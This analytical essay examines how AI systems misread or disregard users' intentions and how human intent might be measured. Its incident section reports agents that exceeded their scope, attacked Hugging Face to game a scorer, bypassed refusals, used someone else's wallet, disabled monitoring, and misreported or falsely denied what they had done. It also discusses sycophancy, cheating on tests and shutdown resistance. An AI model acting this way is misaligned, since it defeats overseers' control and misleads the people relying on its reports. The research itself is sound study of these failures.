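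The researchers trained a model to predict how the user would continue the conversation, and used its predictions to label which requests needed a question. These predictions were only moderately better than chance, and some of the labels are debatable even though the researchers kept only the most confident predictions. When a similar predictor was used to prompt a small Llama model to ask questions, the Llama model's score rose to 54.48%. The improvement may partly reflect agreement between two similar predictors, but it suggests that the Llama model could ask useful questions when prompted to.

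Training may explain why models don't ask for clarification unprompted. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that developers usually reward a model for its next reply, and a complete answer tends to look better than a question. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* similarly argues that asking for clarification can improve the work in the long run even if the user likes it less at the time.

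Wu and colleagues changed the reward to depend on how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. A second language model played the user, with a goal hidden from the first model, and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward depended on whether the conversation achieved the goal, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging the exchange was. A small Llama model trained this way scored an average of 18.5% higher than the best comparison model on writing, coding and mathematics tasks. The absolute scores were still low, and accuracy in mathematics rose only from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

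Instructing the original model to ask questions helped less, and the model sometimes asked unnecessarily. So some failures to ask come from what developers have rewarded, and a better theory of what users mean wouldn't fix them unless developers also changed the reward.

The simulated users had fixed goals, such as producing a particular existing article. Real users may form their goals as they talk, so an assistant trained to draw out an intention could supply one instead. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *CogInstrument*, try to limit this by showing users what the system has inferred. Their system turns a conversation about a plan into a diagram of the user's beliefs, preferences and limits, with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who usually wants a cheap hotel but would pay more for verified reviews has one conditional preference, which a simple list might record as two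 conflicting ones.

The user can edit the diagram, and the system adds suggestions to her part only after she confirms them. Such a diagram might show the engineer an arrow from "the server has a backup" to "old records can go". She still wouldn't know that the server was gone, but an agent with that information could identify which of her wishes depended on the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared the system with ordinary chat in a study of 12 people and report that it increased their trust and gave them more control. The sample is small, and people can trust a system more even if it doesn't understand them better.

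### Wrong guesses that persist

If a model guesses wrongly at first, the user can correct it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

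When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models reached 95.1% of their original performance, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. The drop was mostly in consistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. They tended to propose a full answer before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer even when later messages didn't fit it.

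The researchers also tried having the user repeat everything in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the whole instruction at the start, 59.1 when it received the pieces one by one, and 76.6 after the repetition. Restating the request recovered only about half of the loss, even though the model by then had everything it needed. This is a mild version of the problem with the system that keeps buying apples. Telling GPT-4o what the user wanted was not enough to undo its earlier guesses, though nothing suggests that it had some other aim.

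Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments. The newest models Laban and colleagues tested were from the generation of o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the figures may overstate how often the models of late 2026 misread people. It is hard to predict by how much. Yang and colleagues found that o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, guessed more unstated requirements than a Llama model. But Laban and colleagues found that stronger models and reasoning models got lost about as badly as the others.

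### What the agents knew in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a target program through a specified weakness. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

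Many agents had received impossible tasks, because nobody had realised that the specified weakness couldn't be exploited. They looked for a way to pass anyway and soon found out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. In a summary published under the same title, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared credentials and computing resources.

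The agents seem to have understood what the testers wanted. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. They also planned to make the result look honestly earned, which they would have had no reason to do unless they expected the testers to care. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, some agents questioned whether a proposed step was "within scope", and one suggested that they needed permission. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* quotes its account of an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. At least some agents could therefore tell from the available information that they should stop.

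The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they expected, and without it they could have cheated successfully. Correcting this belief would have made cheating easier without bringing the agents closer to doing what the testers intended.

OpenAI agrees that the agents departed from their assignments, and describes their actions in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It also says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype the company never meant to release. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can knowingly exceed their instructions, but weak evidence about how often released products do so.

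The agents' motives are difficult to establish even with detailed records. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early account in The Decoder, reports that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, but METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far too many to read closely, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples METR saw were small trials.

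Two findings also complicate the idea that each agent simply wanted a high score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Although many worked hard to fool the automated scorer, Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's report is little help with such questions because it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains.

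### Incidents disclosed in October 2026

Later disclosures include clearer cases of disregard and some that are harder to classify. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI called two of four newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, all four happened in June.

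In one case, an agent knew it was not supposed to use the internet but found a way to do so. It kept developing its method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after finishing the task. Because the agent knew the rule, misreading can't explain this, and eagerness to finish the task doesn't fully explain it either. In another case, a website refused an agent's request for hospital data, and the agent persisted until it got around the refusal. The agent raised ethical doubts at several stages of its recorded reasoning but didn't stop.

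A third agent had to update a trading app on a test network, where the cryptocurrency has no real value, but nobody had given it a wallet to pay the fees. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes how it used somebody else's wallet. The agent considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was, because the access details were public and the money was worthless. It then reported that it had finished the job but left out how it had paid. The agent's conclusion allowed it to continue, and it didn't check with the people who could have told it whether this was permissible.

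ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more recent cases that follow the same pattern. In one, an agent carrying out a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring to match a reference version. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

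These look like misreadings, because the agents read an instruction more broadly than its author intended. But people who want to finish a job tend to interpret permission generously, and may be partly aware of it. The second agent later told its user, falsely, that it had not removed the monitoring. That could mean it knew she would object, though models also make honest errors when they describe their own work. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

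Training is one possible cause. Financiarul quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that automated scorers did not detect cheating by OpenAI's agents and so rewarded it, which would make the agents more likely to cheat again. If he is right, the most direct remedy is to improve the scoring, because agents with a more accurate model of the user's intentions would still be rewarded for cheating.

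This evidence doesn't show whether misreading or disregard is more common. OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases by mid-October, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how often agents did similar work and stayed within their limits. The studies of misreading do give rates, but for tasks that researchers chose. Ordinary users probably encounter misunderstandings far more often than disregard, but the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved agents that had at least considered whether their actions were allowed.

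### Asking the system what the user wanted

An investigator could try to tell misreading from disregard by asking the system what its user wanted and comparing the answer with what the system did. The user would first have to record her intention independently. In the engineer's case, she would write down that she wants the records kept, then give the agent only her usual instruction and let it work.

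| What the agent says she wanted | What it does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To clear out old files, including the records | Deletes them | It misread her |
| To keep the records | Deletes them | It disregarded her wishes, or failed to carry them out |
| To clear out old files, including the records | Keeps them | Its answer is untrue, or it has no stable view of what she wants |

If the investigator asks the question before the agent acts, she may remind it to be careful and so prevent the failure. If she asks afterwards, the agent may offer whatever explanation makes its action look reasonable. The agent that denied removing the monitoring shows that such answers may be very unreliable.

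A better method is to copy the agent just before it acts, question the copy and let the original continue. The copy has the same information but has not yet done anything it might defend. But a correct answer from the copy shows only that the knowledge was available. The original may not have used it, like the driver who knew her exit but missed it. To check for such a lapse, the investigator could run the task again with a short reminder. An agent that had merely lost track of what the user wanted should now act differently, whereas one pursuing something else probably wouldn't.

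Sometimes an agent's recorded reasoning shows that it knew an action was out of scope, so nobody needs to ask it. For example, the agent may write that the action is out of scope and then take it anyway. But this evidence is reliable only if the recorded reasoning reflects what actually guided the action.

### A formal test of what an agent intends

Comparing an answer with an action can show that an agent acted against its user's wishes, but not what it was after instead. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that could help. An agent that chose action $a$ intended to cause an outcome $o$ if guaranteeing that some other action $a'$ would also cause $o$ would make $a'$ just as good for the agent. In simplified notation, the test is whether

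$$E[U\mid a',\ o\ \text{guaranteed}]\;\ge\;E[U\mid a]$$

where $E[U]$ is the utility that the agent expects. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so growth is what she intended.

Suppose an automatic checker gives the engineer's agent 10 points for deleting the old records and 6 for archiving them, and the agent cares only about points. If archiving were also certain to earn 10 points, it would be just as good as deleting, so the agent intended to get the high score. If instead the records were certain to be lost even when archived, archiving would still earn only 6 points, and the agent would still prefer to delete. By this definition, it did not intend to destroy the records, even if it knew that it would.

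Ward and colleagues want foreseen side effects to count as unintended. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but destroying the car is only a side effect. Knobe's chairman likewise harms the environment as a known side effect of pursuing profit. An agent can therefore disregard its user's wishes without intending to frustrate them. An investigator who looked only for hostile intentions would miss this, so she needs to know both what the agent understood and what it was trying to achieve.

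The definition also covers means. A robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee intends to resist, because it wouldn't resist if it were sure to stay on anyway. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer intended the attack as a means if they would have dropped it after getting the same information another way. People and machines may act for several reasons at once, none of which is enough alone, so Ward and colleagues refine the definition to test groups of outcomes together.

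An investigator could use this approach to separate an agent that misread the engineer from one that was after the score, by changing one fact at a time:

| Change to the situation | An agent that misread her | An agent that wants the score |
|---|---|---|
| The checker will give full marks whatever the agent does | Still deletes the records | No longer has a reason to prefer deleting them |
| The agent learns that the records have no backup and that she wants them kept | Archives them | Still deletes them |

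The test depends on strong assumptions. It needs a causal model of the situation that includes the outcomes the agent might care about. The model contains only one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a policy for a whole task. If the investigator can observe only the agent's behaviour and not its beliefs, Ward and colleagues assume that the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it would choose the best action under every change of this kind. They also assume that it changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows why some such assumption is unavoidable.

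It is hard to apply to language models. In Laban and colleagues' conversations, a model's best and worst attempts at the same instruction differed by an average of 50 points out of 100, so a change in an agent's behaviour may be due to chance, and an investigator would have to repeat each version many times. The agent would also have to believe the guarantee. If it suspected a trick, it might behave as though nothing had changed. Hundreds of agents sharing information over several days would be even harder to treat as a single decision, which may be why the reasons for the Hugging Face attack are easier to describe case by case than to prove.

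### Failures that fit neither class

Some failures involve neither misreading nor disregard. If the engineer had never thought about the old records, she had no intention about them that the agent could misread or disregard. Research on how people form intentions is most useful in such cases, because the agent has to recognise that the user has not yet decided.

A system may also know what the user wants, try to provide it and fail. When Yang and colleagues stated nearly every requirement in their prompts, the models had little left to guess but met fewer of the stated requirements. The models Laban and colleagues tested did badly even after the user had repeated everything. Better engineering might fix both problems, but describing the user's wishes in more detail could make the first one worse by lengthening the prompt.

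A refusal that the developer requires is also hard to classify. Whether it counts as disregard depends on who the principal is, which no test of the model's understanding can settle.

The agents that treated routine instructions as permission are the hardest cases, because the task they were trying to finish may have influenced how they read those instructions. A clearer statement of the user's wishes would probably help, since the agents did consider whether they had permission before wrongly concluding that they did. If the engineer had written "never delete the only copy of anything", her agent would have had less room for a convenient interpretation. But it could still have concluded that an old printout counts as a copy, and she couldn't have listed every such excuse in advance.

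## What a measure of human intent would have to show

The engineer can't list every bad excuse in advance, so her agent will sometimes have to estimate what she wants in a case she never mentioned. A measure of human intent is any procedure that estimates this from evidence about a person, such as her answers, ratings or past actions. Developers already use a rough measure when they train models on human feedback. Researchers who want psychologists to help with alignment are in effect promising a better one, which they could test against six requirements.

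| Requirement | Question in the engineer's case |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Would she say the same about her old records if someone asked again tomorrow? |
| Validity | Does the measure predict the result she will stand by next month, or the one that pleases her today? |
| Transfer | Does it still work when the agent writes code she can't read? |
| Independence | Would she want the same thing if she had never talked to the agent? |
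| Several principals | What does it report when her colleagues want something else? |
| Practical gain | Does an agent that uses it serve her better than one trained on ordinary ratings? |

The most closely related evidence is mostly about moral judgements and ratings of chatbot answers. It is more useful for understanding why each requirement is hard to meet than for judging whether a measure of intent could meet it.

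### Giving the same answer on another day

To test reliability, researchers could have people write down what they want from a task, then ask them again before anyone starts it, with the earlier answers hidden, the options reordered and some of the questions reworded. They would also ask anyone who gave a different answer whether they had changed their mind, since that would be legitimate. The delay has to be short because someone who intends to tidy a folder by Friday may no longer intend to on Saturday.

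Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people faced the same six comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided them. Answers were less stable when people found the choice difficult, and difficult choices are where an assistant most needs to know what someone wants.

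In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the comparison. This instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The 404 came from more than 1,400 participants, so those who stayed and passed the attention checks may not be typical.

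Ratings of chatbot answers seem less stable than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

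In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the pairs in one dataset and 35.7% in the other. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 35.7% figure overstates the inconsistency because it comes from seven prompt pairs, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

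Unstable answers would count against the programme if they concerned things people care about, rather than something as minor as a greeting. If the engineer's answer about destroying the only copy of her records changed with the wording of the question, and she denied having changed her mind, there would be little intent to measure.

### Why agreement does not prove validity

Suppose a rater chooses between two answers and picks the one she would endorse on reflection 85% of the time, with an independent chance of error each time. Two of her ratings of the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

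$$0.85^2+0.15^2=0.7225+0.0225=0.745$$

A model that perfectly predicts what she would endorse matches her individual ratings only 85% of the time, because the other 15% are mistakes. A developer who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the model was faulty.

The calculation also works in reverse. In the three-day retest, people agreed with themselves about strong preferences 73.9% of the time, so they may have picked what they would endorse about 85% of the time. But they may also have picked it only about 15% of the time, since both rates give the same agreement of 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²). A steady bias can produce even more agreement, as the last row shows.

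| How the rater chooses | How often she picks what she would endorse | How often two ratings agree |
|---|---|---|
| By her considered view, with random slips | 85% | 74.5% |
| By a bias towards the wrong answer, with random slips | 15% | 74.5% |
| Always the longer answer, which happens to be the better one in 60% of pairs | 60% | 100% |

Low reliability therefore limits how well a measure can do, but a reliable measure may still be measuring the wrong thing. This matters when deciding whether to discard inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with ratings of how harmful various prompts were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has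 little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly be selecting strict raters. If so, the remaining verdicts would be easier to reproduce but no closer to what people would endorse.

### What pleases people and what they later endorse

Testing whether a measure is valid requires a standard other than the rating itself. Researchers could ask the engineer to record what she wants, show her the result and have her rate it immediately. A month later, after she has worked with the folder, they could ask whether she still endorses what the agent did. The test is informative when her two judgements differ, and a valid measure should then predict the later one.

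The engineer's later judgement has faults too. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they had never made, so she might just have got used to what she received. Researchers would need to check her later judgement against her original record. If the two conflicted, they would need to ask what she had learned in between.

Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false, is the best-known reason to doubt immediate ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in data used to train such assistants, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and preference models, which developers train to predict people's choices, sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic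 answer above a correct one.

The evidence that people reward flattery and that training then amplifies it was already mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers harder against the preference model Anthropic had used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The preference model rewarded several other things besides sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It examines three preference datasets using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. The paper concludes that whether preference data contain pressure to agree depends on the subject, the user and how researchers collected the ratings. It also describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues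 in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their dealings with other people.

These datasets record what people preferred at the time, so they can't show how often people would later regret those preferences. A new measure would fail the test if it predicted people's immediate ratings better than their later judgements in cases where the two differ, since developers already have that immediate feedback.

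### Tasks the person cannot check

Some tasks are hard to define but easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On other tasks, people make systematic errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on people's approval will concentrate a system's remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. It cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the work gets harder to verify.

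The paper describes two possible solutions. Developers can train a system on tasks people can check and rely on it to behave the same way on tasks they can't, or they can divide a difficult task into parts that people can check. With the first approach, developers have to predict how the training will carry over, because they can't directly measure success on the difficult task.

A measure of intent might carry over better than ratings do to code people can't read. The engineer's wish to keep the only copy of her records is just as simple when she can't read the agent's code, but she can't tell whether the code will preserve that copy. If the measure records which results she wants, another method could check the code against them. This works only if she can understand the results, and some tasks have consequences that are as hard to understand as the code.

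Researchers could test a measure of intent on tasks that users can't check but experts can. They would build the measure using only tasks the user can check, then have it choose between the agent's solutions to harder ones. An expert would explain what each solution does, and the user would say which one she had wanted. The measure should match her informed answers more often than her own unaided ratings do.

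In Shi and colleagues' results, people who saw an AI's suggested answers did worse than people without help on the questions the AI got wrong. A measure that relies on AI explanations could fail in the same way. A sign of this failure would be that accuracy falls as tasks get harder while users approve just as often. Even a measure that avoided this failure would remain untested on tasks that no expert can check.

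### Wants that the AI has changed

A measure can be accurate and still record a want that the AI created. Mitelut and colleagues treat this as a danger to people in their argument about loss of agency. It is also a measurement problem, because a system can improve its score by changing the wants it is supposed to measure.

Carroll and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in 2024, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises it and tries to extend it. Standard reinforcement learning gives a system a fixed reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' version, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function is part of the situation the system acts on, so each action can change both the world and the standard by which the person will judge what happens next.

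In the example of the engineer's folder, suppose her agent could persuade her that old test records are just clutter. The invented numbers below show how much she would value each course of action by her original standards and by her standards after being persuaded.

| What the agent does | Value by her original wants | Value by her wants after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Archives the records without persuading her | 10 | 4 |
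| Persuades her, then deletes them | −10 | 12 |

An agent that goes by her original wants will archive the records. One that goes by whatever she wants at the end gets 10 if it doesn't persuade her, because her wants stay the same, and 12 if it does, so it will persuade her and delete the records. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues show that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour a person's early preferences, training on human feedback favours her judgements after the interaction, and recommender systems favour whatever engages her now.

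Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. In the table, the rule allows archiving and forbids deletion. But if persuasion would make her find an archive slightly annoying and rate it −1, the agent could only do nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real cases.

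They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. They describe preferences as having four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values) and propose limits on how a system may change them. One limit is that the person must endorse the result on reflection:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon$$

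Here $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is what she wants at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she then is. The most dissatisfaction the system may cause is $\varepsilon$. This limit alone would permit the deletion, because an engineer who has been thoroughly persuaded isn't dissatisfied. Kanwal and Tran therefore want further protection against manipulation and false beliefs. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, and they leave open how to measure most of its quantities.

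Researchers could record people's intentions before they use an AI system, then randomly assign them to talk to an agent that benefits from changing their minds, read the same facts in a neutral form, or do neither. The last group is essential because people in the kidney study changed 6% to 20% of their answers with no AI trying to influence them. Without that group, researchers would mistake ordinary instability for the agent's influence. The group that reads neutral facts helps researchers distinguish informing people from manipulating them, though an agent can also mislead through its choice of facts.

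Experiments like this are feasible on a large scale. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which changing what 689,003 Facebook users saw altered the emotions they expressed, although emotions are not intentions. A measure of intent would fail if people who had talked to the agent moved towards whatever was easiest for the agent, by more than the neutral facts would explain, and the measure showed only that they were getting what they wanted.

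### Principals who want different things

When several people rate the same answer differently, developers often treat the disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a careful version of this approach. It estimates how likely each rater is to give each possible rating, given the true preference, and uses these estimates to weight the data. It explicitly assumes that a true preference exists.

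That is reasonable if the raters are checking a sum. But in one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, 52.9% of responses favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, while participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Two responses would therefore agree about half the time if they came from different people, and roughly three-quarters of the time if they came from the same person. A method designed to find one true preference would have to treat nearly half of these fairly steady people as unreliable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which had people carefully verify preference data, also found many pairs so subjective or context-dependent that trained annotators struggled to choose, and it questions whether a single reward model can represent such a range of preferences.

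Some apparent conflicts arise because people interpret a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. A clearer question would remove that disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve a conflict between two colleagues who understand each other perfectly and want different things done with the same folder.

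Researchers could test a measure on the ordinary messages of small teams that share a task, after each member has privately recorded what she wants. The measure would have to report each person's intention and identify where those intentions conflict. The researchers would then make sure everyone understood the wording the same way and ask again what each person wanted, to see which conflicts were real. The measure would fail if it reported one confident answer for a team whose members consistently disagree. It would not have to determine whose intention should prevail, because that depends on who has authority over the task.

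### Whether people are better served

A measure that met all these requirements would still be of little use if ordinary feedback produced equally good assistants with less effort. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency improves the reward models trained on them. The results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* are more encouraging. Reward models trained on carefully verified data did substantially better on every benchmark tested, though benchmark scores aren't evidence that any particular user got what she wanted.

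*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer, because its participants judged answers based on their own queries and personal information. Using this information did not reliably help. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their information in 38.7% of comparisons and the one that did not in 41.9%. When the model was told to use personal information whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs in which the information made a big difference, so the gap in either direction might be smaller in everyday use.

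They then trained a reward model on these judgements. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, it predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. If a perfect model would match about 85% of strong preferences, as the retest suggests, the new model closed about half the gap between the judge and that ceiling. The new model predicts choices better, but it remains to be seen whether an assistant trained with it would serve people better.

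A fair trial would start with two copies of the same model. Developers would train one on the measure of intent and the other on ordinary ratings, using the same amount of people's time for each. Users would record what they wanted, work with one of the two without knowing which, and report weeks later whether they endorsed the results. The researchers would also count corrections and serious mistakes. There would be much less practical reason to pursue the programme if the two copies did equally well, or if the one trained on the measure of intent did better only on immediate ratings.

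### How much feedback can reveal

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to think that ordinary feedback can reveal only so much about what a person wants. In its two-stage model, a person forms a judgement, $H$, from what she wants, $U$, and then expresses that judgement as feedback, $Y$. Her thinking is limited in the first stage, and her means of expression in the second. The engineer, for example, wants her records kept, considers the agent's plan for half a minute, and clicks one of two buttons. Neither stage can add information about what she wants, so the feedback reveals no more than the more limited stage lets through. Cao calls this limit the capacity, $C$.

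Now suppose that she could want any of $M$ equally likely things, each so different that an action suited to one suits none of the others. The system has to guess which one she wants from her feedback. A standard result called Fano's inequality gives the lowest error rate that any guesser could achieve. If a right guess costs nothing and a wrong guess costs 1, and capacity is in bits, the average loss $R$ satisfies

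$$R\ge 1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 possible wants, $\log_2 M$ is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the system must fail at least half the time. To fail no more than 10% of the time, it needs at least 8 bits.

When the rater who is right 85% of the time chooses between two answers, her choice reveals at most about 0.39 bits. The system would need at least 21 such comparisons about the same want to reach 8 bits, even if her errors were independent and the questions were well chosen. The problem is harder with several principals. If each of four colleagues could want any of 1,024 things, the system would have 40 bits to discover.

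Cao emphasises that the limit doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so adding labels alone can't overcome it. This is true in the model, where each label concerns a separate want and the system acts on one piece of feedback about the want at hand. Asking the engineer more questions about the same folder could still help, because a series of questions can have a higher capacity than one. The result therefore supports collecting richer feedback about each want, which the programme hopes to provide.

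Cao also derives an upper limit on error from the same capacity, but the two limits apply to the same quantity only under matching assumptions about the data and the loss. Once a system has learned what the feedback can reveal, further training may fit the quirks of the people giving the feedback. Cao suggests this could help explain sycophancy. The existence of sycophancy is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it.

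The proof doesn't establish how many bits real people's feedback carries, and Cao lists measuring this as future work. It also assumes that the situation gives no clue about which of the $M$ things the person wants. If a language model can predict that people rarely want to destroy their only copies, it starts with far fewer than 1,024 serious possibilities. The formal model also assumes that $U$ exists before anyone asks about it, so it doesn't cover preferences that the engineer constructs when asked.
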